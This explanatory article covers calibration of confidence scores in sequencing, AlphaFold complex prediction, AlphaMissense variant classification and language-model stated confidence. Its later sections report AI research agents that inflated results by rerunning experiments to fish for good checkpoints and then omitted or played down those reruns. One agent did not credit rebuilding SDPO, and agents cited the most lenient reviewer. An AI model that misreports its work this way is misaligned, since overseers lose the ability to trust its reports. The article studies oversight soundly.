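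They used isotonic regression, which assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. Suppose ten models, ordered from lowest to highest ipTM, have these results: fail, fail, pass, fail, fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass. Where a failure follows a pass, the chance of passing would fall as ipTM rises. The method merges such neighbours and assigns them their combined pass rate, repeating this until the values never fall.

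| ipTM of the models | Passed | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.42 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 | 1 of 3 | 0.33 |
| 0.71, 0.78 | 1 of 2 | 0.50 |
| 0.84, 0.90, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

Of all the curves that never fall, this one has the smallest squared error on the ten results. (Nobody should believe a probability of 1 based on three models, and real fits use many more.)

Because the calibration curve never falls, a model with a higher ipTM can tie with a lower-scoring model but can't rank below it. In the table, 0.50 and 0.66 become a tie. Such ties slightly reduced the AUC, for example from 0.891 to 0.884. Calibration also can't improve a bad ranking, since it never reverses the order of two models.

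Sagadinov and colleagues fitted the antibody curves to 269,105 AlphaFold 3 models of antibodies bound to their targets and tested them on complexes released later. For complexes in general, they fitted curves to AlphaFold-Multimer models of 1,922 complexes, testing each complex with a curve fitted to others. They also applied the general curves unchanged to 304 complexes in the AlphaFold database that have experimental structures. The table gives the expected calibration error, first for ipTM read as a probability and then for the fitted curve.

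| DockQ at least | Antibodies | General complexes | AlphaFold database, with the general curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.23 | 0.15 → 0.03 | 0.08 → 0.02 | 0.10 → 0.12 |
| 0.49 | 0.19 → 0.01 | 0.20 → 0.01 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 → 0.01 | 0.44 → 0.01 | 0.31 → 0.08 |

The improvement within each of the first two collections is large, especially at the strictest threshold. If the gaps are all in the same direction, a biologist who treated ipTM as a probability for 100 general complexes would expect 44 more high-quality models than there are.

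No single score could have equaled the probability of reaching each of the three DockQ thresholds. If a laboratory keeps every model with an ipTM above 0.8, more of those models will reach a DockQ of 0.23 than of 0.80, but their ipTM values are the same for both thresholds. pDockQ2, which was fitted to predict DockQ itself, has the same problem.

### Carrying the curve to new proteins

On the AlphaFold database, the general curve did worse than raw ipTM at two of the three thresholds. ipTM ranked these complexes about as well as the general ones, so the problem was calibration rather than discrimination. The general collection includes assemblies of up to six chains, while the database set contains only pairs, most of them homodimers. Sagadinov and colleagues didn't test which difference between the collections mattered.

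They tested how many local examples it would take to fix this. At the strictest threshold, a curve fitted to just five complexes from the database was much better than raw ipTM. At the other two thresholds, it took about 30 complexes to get a lower calibration error than raw ipTM, and the Brier score improved more slowly. These results are averages over 100 random draws, so a laboratory with a single sample could get a better or worse result.

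Thirty examples is a modest number if the structures already exist, but a biologist who takes them from the PDB may pick complexes in AlphaFold's training data. AlphaFold would probably predict those structures unusually well, so the fitted probabilities would be too high for new complexes.

The choice of score matters more than calibration when the ranking is poor. ipSAE, the alternative that ignores floppy tails, ranked the database complexes slightly better than ipTM but did far worse on antibodies, with an area under the curve of 0.75 against ipTM's 0.93 at the lowest threshold.

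Even when well fitted, the probability is only the chance that the model is good if the complex exists. A biologist can't use it to determine whether two proteins bind, because Sagadinov and colleagues left out the pairs that don't interact.

### Pinc, a score made of contact probabilities

Badonyi and Toth‐Petroczy start from PAE instead of ipTM in *A simple probabilistic AlphaFold interaction score*. They use geometry to turn the expected position error for a pair of residues into the probability that the two are in contact. Their score, Pinc, is the average of these probabilities between two chains. The only adjustable number is the distance that counts as contact, which they fixed from data. The probabilities matched the share of contacts that experimental structures confirm, and Pinc separated good from bad predictions at least as well as more complicated scores on five benchmarks.

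Pinc is easier to explain than ipTM. A value of 0.7 means that about 70% of the contacts should be real, not that the whole complex has a 70% chance of being right. A Pinc of 0.5 could mean that half of the contacts are real, or that the two proteins are equally likely to fit together exactly as shown or in a completely different way. The probabilities for single residues may be more useful, since a biologist can use them to choose which residues to mutate in a binding test.

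### AlphaMissense and the words "likely pathogenic"

Missense variants are DNA changes that replace one amino acid in a protein with another. Most are harmless (benign), but some cause disease (pathogenic). AlphaMissense, another DeepMind model, scores each possible variant from 0 to 1 and labels everything above 0.564 "likely pathogenic". According to EMBL-EBI's *Understanding pathogenicity scores from AlphaMissense*, the developers chose the cut-offs for 90% precision, meaning that nine in ten variants labelled "likely pathogenic" should actually be pathogenic.

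Clinical laboratories use the label "likely pathogenic" differently from AlphaMissense. They follow guidelines from two American professional bodies, the ACMG and the AMP, under which an analyst combines several kinds of evidence, such as how common the variant is, laboratory tests of the protein and computer predictions. "Likely pathogenic" is one of five possible conclusions and corresponds to a 90% to 99% probability that the variant is pathogenic, given all the evidence. AlphaMissense's label is based on one computer prediction. The two definitions are easy to confuse because both include the figure of 90%.

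In *Calibration of additional computational tools expands ClinGen recommendation options for variant classification*, Bergquist, Stenton and colleagues (2025) object to the developers' claim that 32% of all missense variants are "likely pathogenic", because the term is inconsistent with clinical usage. Illumina's annotation software imports this label along with the score, so an analyst can find "likely_pathogenic" next to a patient's variant in a results file.

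### How calibration turned the scores into evidence

ClinGen, an American programme that sets standards for judging genes and variants, now has calibrated cut-offs for such tools. Pejaver, Byrne and colleagues (2022) developed the method in *Calibration of computational tools for missense variant pathogenicity classification and ClinGen recommendations*. They collected 11,834 variants that experts had already classified in ClinVar, a public archive, and removed those the tools were known to have been trained on. For each possible score, they used variants with similar scores to calculate how much more common that score was among pathogenic variants than among benign ones. This is the likelihood ratio, the quantity that the radiologists gave too little weight.

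A likelihood ratio of at least 2.4 counts as supporting evidence of disease, 5.8 as moderate, 33.5 as strong and 1,124 as very strong. In a newer version of the guidelines, these grades are worth 1, 2, 4 and 8 points. Each point multiplies the odds by about 2.4, so points, like Phred scores, are logarithmic. Pejaver and colleagues estimated that 4.41% of rare missense variants in disease genes are pathogenic, or odds of about 0.046. Six points raise those odds to about 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, which is the minimum for "likely pathogenic".

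Bergquist and colleagues applied the method to AlphaMissense. The probabilities in the last column are minimums and assume the base rate of 4.41%.

| AlphaMissense score | Developers' label | Calibrated evidence | Probability of being pathogenic |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.169 | likely benign | 1 to 3 points towards benign | not applicable |
| 0.170 to 0.34 | likely benign | none | not applicable |
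| 0.34 to 0.564 | uncertain | none | not applicable |
| 0.564 to 0.791 | likely pathogenic | none | not applicable |
| 0.792 to 0.905 | likely pathogenic | supporting, 1 point | 10% |
| 0.906 to 0.971 | likely pathogenic | moderate, 2 points | 21% |
| 0.972 to 0.989 | likely pathogenic | 3 points | 39% |
| 0.990 or above | likely pathogenic | strong, 4 points | 61% |

A variant that scores 0.75 therefore has the label "likely pathogenic" but gets no points. Even a score of 0.99 gets two points fewer than the clinical category of the same name requires.

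Part of the difference comes from averaging. A precision of 90% describes all the variants above a cut-off together, so variants scoring near 1 make up for those scoring near 0.564. Pejaver and colleagues calculated the ratio at each score instead, because a variant just above a cut-off would otherwise get credit for the stronger evidence at higher scores. They found worse cases among older tools, such as CADD, whose recommended cut-off of 20 falls in a range that counts as moderate evidence that a variant is benign.

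The base rate accounts for another part of the discrepancy. According to the EMBL-EBI page, 8 out of 10 variants with a score of 0.8 are likely to be pathogenic, while the table puts such a variant in the 10% band. Both can be right, because a likelihood ratio between 2.4 and 5.8 raises a base rate of 4.41% to a probability of 10% to 21%, but raises a base rate of 50% to 71% to 85%. "8 out of 10" would suit a collection in which about half of the variants are pathogenic, but it would badly mislead someone looking at rare variants in an ordinary genome.

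Pejaver and colleagues also require laboratory analysts to choose one tool before seeing its result, so that no one can try several and pick the most alarming. A second rule caps the combined points from the tool and from the variant's position in a critical part of the protein at four. The tools already use signs of a critical position, such as conservation across species, so adding both in full would count the same evidence twice.

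### What each conversion needs

All these conversions need a defined event, cases in which someone knows the outcome, and new cases that resemble the old ones.

| Conversion | Event | Known outcomes | What has to match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phred score | the base is wrong | DNA of known sequence, or mismatches outside known variants | chemistry, machine and quality of the variant catalogue |
| Isotonic ipTM | DockQ reaches a chosen threshold | models of complexes with experimental structures | type of complex and prediction program |
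| Pinc | two residues are in contact | contacts in experimental structures | probably the type of complex |
| Graded evidence | the variant causes disease | variants classified by experts | base rate and, ideally, the gene |

Sequencing has by far the best supply of outcomes to calibrate against, because one run on a known genome provides millions of checked bases. Outcomes are least certain for gene variants, because ClinVar classifications are expert judgments, some of which may have relied on the same kind of computer prediction that the calibration is meant to test. Missing scores can also distort the sample. Bergquist and colleagues declined to recommend cut-offs for the tool EVE because EVE had no scores for about half of the benign variants.

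Researchers partly choose the base rate. *Prediction of human missense variant effects from functional evidence* uses 10% instead of 4.41% and requires a likelihood ratio of 350 for the top grade. Under the same rules, strong evidence then requires a ratio of only 18.7 (the square root of 350). A score with a ratio of 25 would be strong evidence in that study but moderate in Pejaver and colleagues' study.

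Thresholds set for the whole genome may also be wrong for a particular gene. *REVELations Uncovering Hidden Heterogeneity Lurking in the Generalized Calibration of Computational Tools* examines this problem in four cancer genes. *Gene- and domain-aware calibration increases the clinical utility of variant effect predictors* proposes separate thresholds for individual genes. These fit each gene more closely but are less certain, because most genes have few classified variants.

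### Whether users decide better

The best evidence that recalibration improves decisions comes from sequencing, where the score is usually read by another program. Lee and colleagues compared variants found with and without recalibration against a trusted set of human variants. Recalibration made the results more precise for all four programs they tested, including three newer ones that many researchers run without it. The gains were below half a percentage point, but across millions of variants that removes thousands of false ones.

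Nobody seems to have shown that converting scores into probabilities helps people read a tool's confidence correctly. Sagadinov and colleagues found that calibrated probabilities closely predicted how many of the selected models would pass, which should help a laboratory decide whether a batch is worth testing. If a laboratory always tests the top 50 models, calibration won't change which ones it picks, because the order stays the same apart from ties.

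In genetics, Bergquist and colleagues found that the grades held up on variants classified later. Some geneticists worried that the new rules would produce too much strong evidence, but *Assessment of the evidence yield for the calibrated PP3/BP4 computational recommendations* reports a median of one such variant per person among 300 people with rare diseases. *Reclassification of missense variant pathogenicity using ClinGen recommendations* (Dubé, Kim and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the calibrated cut-offs change the classification of uncertain variants. In *Comprehensive evaluation of AlphaMissense predictions by evidence quantification*, adding AlphaMissense's prediction as evidence moved 56 uncertain variants to "likely pathogenic" and left 866 others uncertain with a different number of points. Counting these changes can't establish whether the new categories are right, and a new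 category helps a patient only if it is.

One reason to expect graded evidence to work better than the probabilities shown to radiologists is that the rules for assigning points fix the weight of the AI's evidence in advance and cap one obvious overlap. The radiologists had to weigh that evidence themselves, and they gave it too little weight and counted overlapping evidence twice. Analysts who follow the rules can't make those two mistakes in the same way, but they can still count other overlapping evidence twice, or try several tools and report the most convenient one.

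## Experts supervising language models that state their own confidence

Geneticists could convert AlphaMissense scores into grades of evidence because experts had already classified thousands of variants. A scientist who asks a language model whether a hypothesis is true usually has no such collection of past answers to check the model against. The scientist instead gets stated confidence, the words or number a model outputs to indicate how likely its answer is to be correct. An overseer, meaning anyone who decides whether to accept an AI system's output or conduct, has to judge how far to trust that stated confidence.

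### How stated confidence differs from pLDDT

DeepMind trained AlphaFold to make its confidence score, pLDDT, match a measured quantity, so scores that were too high or too low counted as errors. A language model produces "I'm about 90% sure" the same way it produces the rest of its answer, one likely word after another. The user can't tell from the answer whether the developer trained the model to make such numbers match outcomes.

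Training can make a model's stated confidence less accurate. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose which of several answers they prefer, and the model learns to produce more answers like those. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) suggest in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* that this makes models' explanations too convincing, because people tend to prefer long and detailed ones. They also suggest that once a model has committed to an answer, the most likely continuation is text that supports it. Either effect would make a model sound surer than it should, but they tested neither.

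| | pLDDT | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Form | a number for every residue or atom | words or a number, often for a whole answer |
| Training target | measured agreement with experimental structures | varies; may include the approval of a human or automated grader |
| What it is about | local distances in one structure | whatever the user asked |
| Outcomes to check it against | many structures in the PDB | many for exam questions, few for new research claims |
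| Effect of rewording the request | none | can change the answer and the confidence |

An advantage of stated confidence is that it can address the question the user wants answered. Many biologists misread pLDDT because they wanted to know something it doesn't measure, such as whether two domains touch, but a user can ask a language model that directly. However, the model's stated confidence may be impossible to check. Biologists can agree on how to test a predicted contact, but experts may disagree about what would count as a test of a claim like "this pathway explains the drug's side effects".

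### Four ways to obtain a confidence value

The simplest way to gauge a language model's stated confidence is to read its words, such as "probably" or "I am not certain". A user can also ask the model to give its confidence as a number.

A researcher can instead ask the same question many times and see how often the answers agree. Semantic entropy, one such method, groups the answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are. In its simplest form, it is

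H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers mean the same thing, H is 0. If they split 7, 2 and 1, H is 0.80, and if they split 5 and 5, it is 0.69. The 7–2–1 split therefore counts as more uncertain, even though its most common answer has a larger share. Agreement also can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time, which is the same weakness that repeated ligand poses have in co-folding.

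Researchers can also measure a model's confidence from the probabilities it computes for each possible next word. For multiple-choice questions, Steyvers and colleagues took the probabilities of the letters A to D and rescaled them to add up to 1. For short answers, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability of "true". They cite earlier work in which these probabilities were more accurate than the confidence models stated when asked. Users of a chat program don't normally see these probabilities.

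### Calibration without discrimination

Language models are often better at calibration than at discrimination, which means telling their correct answers from their wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) calls this the discriminative gap and cites three studies from 2025 in which calibration and discrimination were only weakly correlated. It also cites an area under the curve for semantic entropy that averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. That is close to the 0.76 for AlphaFold 3's ligand pLDDT in detecting misplaced molecules, although the two tests have little else in common.

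An area of 0.79 is useful for deciding which answers to check first, but withholding doubtful answers also discards many right ones. In one of the paper's examples, a model with a well-calibrated signal gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut the error rate to 5%, it must discard more than half of its right answers. Out of 1,000 answers, it would keep at most 375 of the 750 right ones, along with about 20 wrong ones, and leave the user without an answer to more than 600 questions. Most of the frontier models the paper compares rarely decline to answer, so they make many errors.

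Newer models answer far more of the standard test questions correctly, but their remaining errors are not necessarily easier to recognize.

The wording of a request may also affect the confidence a language model states, whereas it cannot affect AlphaFold's pLDDT. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns of overconfidence when a model takes on an "Expert" role, and reports disparities in its confidence estimates across race, gender and age. A scientist who starts a request with "You are a leading immunologist" might therefore get answers that are more confident but no more accurate.

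### What readers make of a model's explanation

Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of a model's internal confidence its answers and explanations convey to readers. They recruited 301 people in the United States through a website for research volunteers and gave each person 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation. Without seeing the model's internal probabilities, the participants estimated the probability that each answer was right.

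GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2 answered exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. The researchers chose questions that covered the whole range of the models' internal confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

| Model | Discrimination of internal confidence (area under the curve) | Discrimination of readers' estimates |
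|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers therefore did only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates were also less well calibrated than the models' internal probabilities and were mostly too high on the exam questions.

In the second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the models' explanations and had each one begin with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's internal confidence. Readers' trust closely followed the wording. They also trusted long explanations more than short ones, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

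The researchers then kept only the responses whose wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones. This is encouraging for developers who want models to express doubt honestly. But readers in the same experiment also believed confident wording that was unrelated to the model's internal confidence, so a model that learned to sound sure would probably be believed.

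Matching the model's wording to its confidence improved participants' estimates but not the accuracy of their own answers. A reader who learns that an answer is doubtful still needs to know enough to find a better one. On the exam questions, participants gave their own answer after reading the model's and chose the same one 82% of the time. When they chose differently, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions.

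Experts might do better, but this study can't show it. Steyvers and colleagues compared people who thought they knew a topic well with people who didn't, and found no reliable difference in how well they judged GPT-3.5's answers (0.60 against 0.58). But a high self-rating in high-school physics is a poor proxy for a physicist's expertise. The models are also several generations old, and their answers were short, whereas a scientist supervising an AI agent today may have to judge a whole research paper.

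### Experts who grade an agent's research

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was given before. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would conference submissions.

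The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way, which may have made them harsher. Two papers is also a small sample. But a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had nearly all the same problems, and the agents' own reviewing programs had also rejected the papers.

The graders scored whole papers, so the grades don't show how often agents were right when they called a claim certain. The graders' comments are more informative. David Africa, who graded the paper on personas, said its writing was so "dense and heavily hedged" that it was hard to tell what the agent had found. Viet Nguyen had almost the opposite complaint about the other paper, whose agent tried a few signals from inside the model without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Nguyen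 called that conclusion "a huge leap".

An agent can hedge too much and still fail to show which results are weak. If every result carries a caveat, the reader can't tell which caveats matter, and an unsupported conclusion looks no worse than the rest.

In the second case, the agent had found the problem when it reviewed its own work. It noted that the failure of six hand-designed statistics doesn't establish that nothing works, which is essentially what Nguyen said. But it listed this among many small objections and treated them all as about equally important. Over about fifteen rounds of revision, the self-reviews never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats instead of running a better study. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient of three outside reviewing tools and cited its favourable verdict in their final reports.

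The self-reviews correctly rejected both papers, but both were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same perfect record. Kirgis and colleagues therefore do not conclude that an overseer should read the self-review and skip the paper. To find out whether the self-reviews can distinguish good papers from bad ones, someone would have to run them on good papers as well.

Experts also misjudged the agents before the runs. Nine of the 11 collaborators who answered a question about this expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, but the agents did nearly all the engineering without help.

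### Write-ups that leave things out

Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented their data. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a less reassuring result from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a new method for the later stages of training a language model, giving each 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. The goal was to match SDPO, a recent human method that neither model had seen.

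Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, or 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method achieved none of it. Both agents reported inflated results in their write-ups, because they had repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from chance. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measures, while Sol didn't mention its reruns at all.

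Suppose a useless method scores 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point between runs. The best of ten runs will score about 51.5 on average. A reader who knows about the other nine runs can discount that result, but one who doesn't will see an apparent improvement of 1.5 points. The reported score is a real measurement, so checking it alone would not reveal that it was the best of ten.

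Owen and Bye note that the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The write-ups described the new mechanisms in detail but didn't make clear that these had little effect, and barely acknowledged the earlier work the mechanisms came from. In a further test, GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, and didn't mention it. Its training data probably included the SDPO paper.

A research agent controls what it reports as well as how confident it sounds, so an overseer could be misled by what it leaves out, even if every probability in its write-up were well calibrated. AlphaFold doesn't have this problem because it outputs a pLDDT confidence score for every residue, including the ones it got badly wrong, though a biologist could still omit those when reporting the prediction.

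The two studies may have reached different conclusions about honesty because Epoch's agents had a numerical score to beat, which gave them something to inflate. The studies also used mostly different models. Neither measured calibration directly, which would require an agent to attach a probability to each of its claims and experts to judge, without seeing the probabilities, which claims hold up.

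### Agents that read AlphaFold scores for the user

Some biologists now get AlphaFold's confidence scores through a language model agent, which downloads a prediction, examines its scores and describes the result in prose. The answer can therefore combine AlphaFold's confidence with the language model's own. Google's *Gemini for Science* announces "Science Skills" that connect agents to more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including the AlphaFold database. Google is also offering 10,000 scientists free access to the highest usage tier of Antigravity, its platform for agents, according to the product page of the same name, *Gemini for Science*. Tian, Bileschi and colleagues (2026) present the platform in *Google Antigravity* as a way to find new antimicrobial peptides, evaluate their structures and prioritize them within hours.

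A skill is a text file of instructions, often with some code, that an agent reads before it does a task. Google DeepMind's skill for the AlphaFold database had 997 installs by one registry's count (Claude Marketplaces, *Alphafold Database Fetch And Analyze*). Other groups have published their own AlphaFold skills. The table compares the instructions in Remote OpenClaw's *AlphaFold Database*, which reproduces the DeepMind skill, with those in K-Dense's *AlphaFold Database* and skills.sh's *AlphaFold Predictions*.

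| Instructions | pLDDT above 90 | pLDDT below 50 | PAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's, from Remote OpenClaw | agent reports the share of residues | a high share triggers a disorder warning | a script finds rigid domains |
| K-Dense | "suitable for detailed analysis" | likely disordered or unreliable | below 5 Å confident, 5 to 10 Å moderate, above 15 Å uncertain |
| skills.sh | "can be used as experimental" | likely disordered or wrong | a plot, with no cut-offs |

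The skills.sh entry gives agents a common misreading of pLDDT as an instruction. A biologist who asks an agent whether a binding site is good enough for docking may now be told that it is as good as an experimental structure, without seeing the table the agent took this from.

K-Dense's instructions are more careful. They advise reading pLDDT and PAE together and warn that a high pLDDT doesn't guarantee "functional accuracy". But they also suggest using pLDDT to find stable and unstable regions, although pLDDT doesn't measure stability. Their PAE cut-offs leave a gap between 10 and 15 Å, so if two domains have a PAE of 12 Å, the agent has to choose its own label, and the user won't know that it did. K-Dense's plotting code also colours the most confident pairs yellow, which the AlphaFold database uses for low pLDDT.

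The DeepMind skill handles PAE best. It has scripts for both scores, and the agent must combine their conclusions in its summary and describe the protein's rigid domains. For a protein like MDC1, this could warn a user who would otherwise trust the domain arrangement in the picture. If the protein is highly disordered, the agent must also tell the user to avoid docking or whole-protein structure searches.

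The same skill requires the agent to rely on scripts, rather than its own judgment, to assess disorder and domain boundaries. This sensibly guards against a language model inventing its own reading, but the agent will repeat any mistake in the scripts' rules. The pLDDT script sorts proteins into structured, disordered and mixed, so it may count the near-predictive regions described in *Categorizing prediction modes within low-pLDDT regions of AlphaFold2 structures* as disordered. None of the three sets of instructions mentions that some disordered regions score high, although EMBL-EBI's course warns about this.

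Mistakes in the code may be harder to notice than mistakes in the text. The skills.sh page includes a function that compares a predicted structure with an experimental one by pairing residues by their order in each file. Crystal structures often lack the start of the chain. If ten residues are missing there, the function compares every residue with one ten places away and can report a large error for a perfect prediction. A crystallographer would spot this at once from a picture of the two structures, but the agent may pass on only the number.

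Old instructions also stay in circulation. K-Dense's still describe the database as being at version 4 and having no complexes, though it has since reached version 6 and added well over a million complexes. Plurigrid's *AlphaFold Database*, a skill in another collection, is nearly identical, and the host site labels it as probably a copy of a third. A biologist who asks two agents for independent opinions could get the same cut-offs from both, because both rely on the same text.

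In all these cases, the expert no longer sees how close a value was to a cut-off, which cut-off the agent used or, unless the agent shows it, the PAE plot. The expert instead reads a sentence such as "The protein has two well-defined domains", which sounds equally confident whether the script found a sharp boundary or a marginal one.

Agents might still read the scores better than many people do. They can apply the same rules every time, as the Phenix conversion tool does, and correcting a skill would fix the error for every user who updates it. Nobody has tested whether biologists understand the scores, but the same test would work for agents and be much cheaper to run on them.

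### What carries over to overseers of advanced AI

The distinction between discrimination, calibration and interpretation applies unchanged to stated confidence. The arithmetic of combined claims also applies, and it matters more for agents because their projects have many steps. If each of 40 independent steps has a 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 45%.

Experts who oversee a language model can also double count evidence, as the radiologists did. They do this if they treat the model's repeated answers, its explanation and its review of its own work as separate confirmations, because all three can contain the same mistake.

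AlphaFold's predictions can be checked against experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, but only some AI research has an equivalent. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents developed training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception. On public benchmarks, the agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. The overseer of such a project doesn't need to trust the agent's account, because the benchmark shows whether the method worked.

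Epoch's agents also had a benchmark, but they inflated their results on it by repeating runs. A measurable outcome protects the overseer only if the agent can't choose which measurements count. Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on a benchmark the agents hadn't optimized for, in longer simulated conversations, and on larger models. These tests are much harder to pass by luck.

For many other tasks, no benchmark exists. Chen and colleagues contrast their work with research that is hard to supervise, where people can miss an agent's errors because their own judgment is flawed. An overseer of such research is like a cell biologist who has a predicted structure but no crystal structure to check it against, except that the biologist can at least mutate a residue and see whether binding stops.

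Even where experts have outcomes to check a model's stated confidence against, those outcomes go out of date when the model is replaced. AlphaFold 2 has stayed the same long enough for researchers to test it on thousands of new structures, but Owen and Bye report that new frontier language models came out between the design of their test and the publication of its results. A calibration curve for one language model may not fit its successor, and the expert supervising it may have collected only a few dozen outcomes before the switch.

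The largest difference is that training may reward a language model for sounding right. The closest case in protein science is design software such as BindCraft. A high score on one of its designs is weaker evidence than the same score on a natural protein, because the software searched for sequences that score highly. Protein designers know about this search and can test the designs in a laboratory. Someone overseeing a language model often doesn't know whether its training rewarded confident answers, and can't tell from a confident answer whether the model learned to be accurate or to please its graders.
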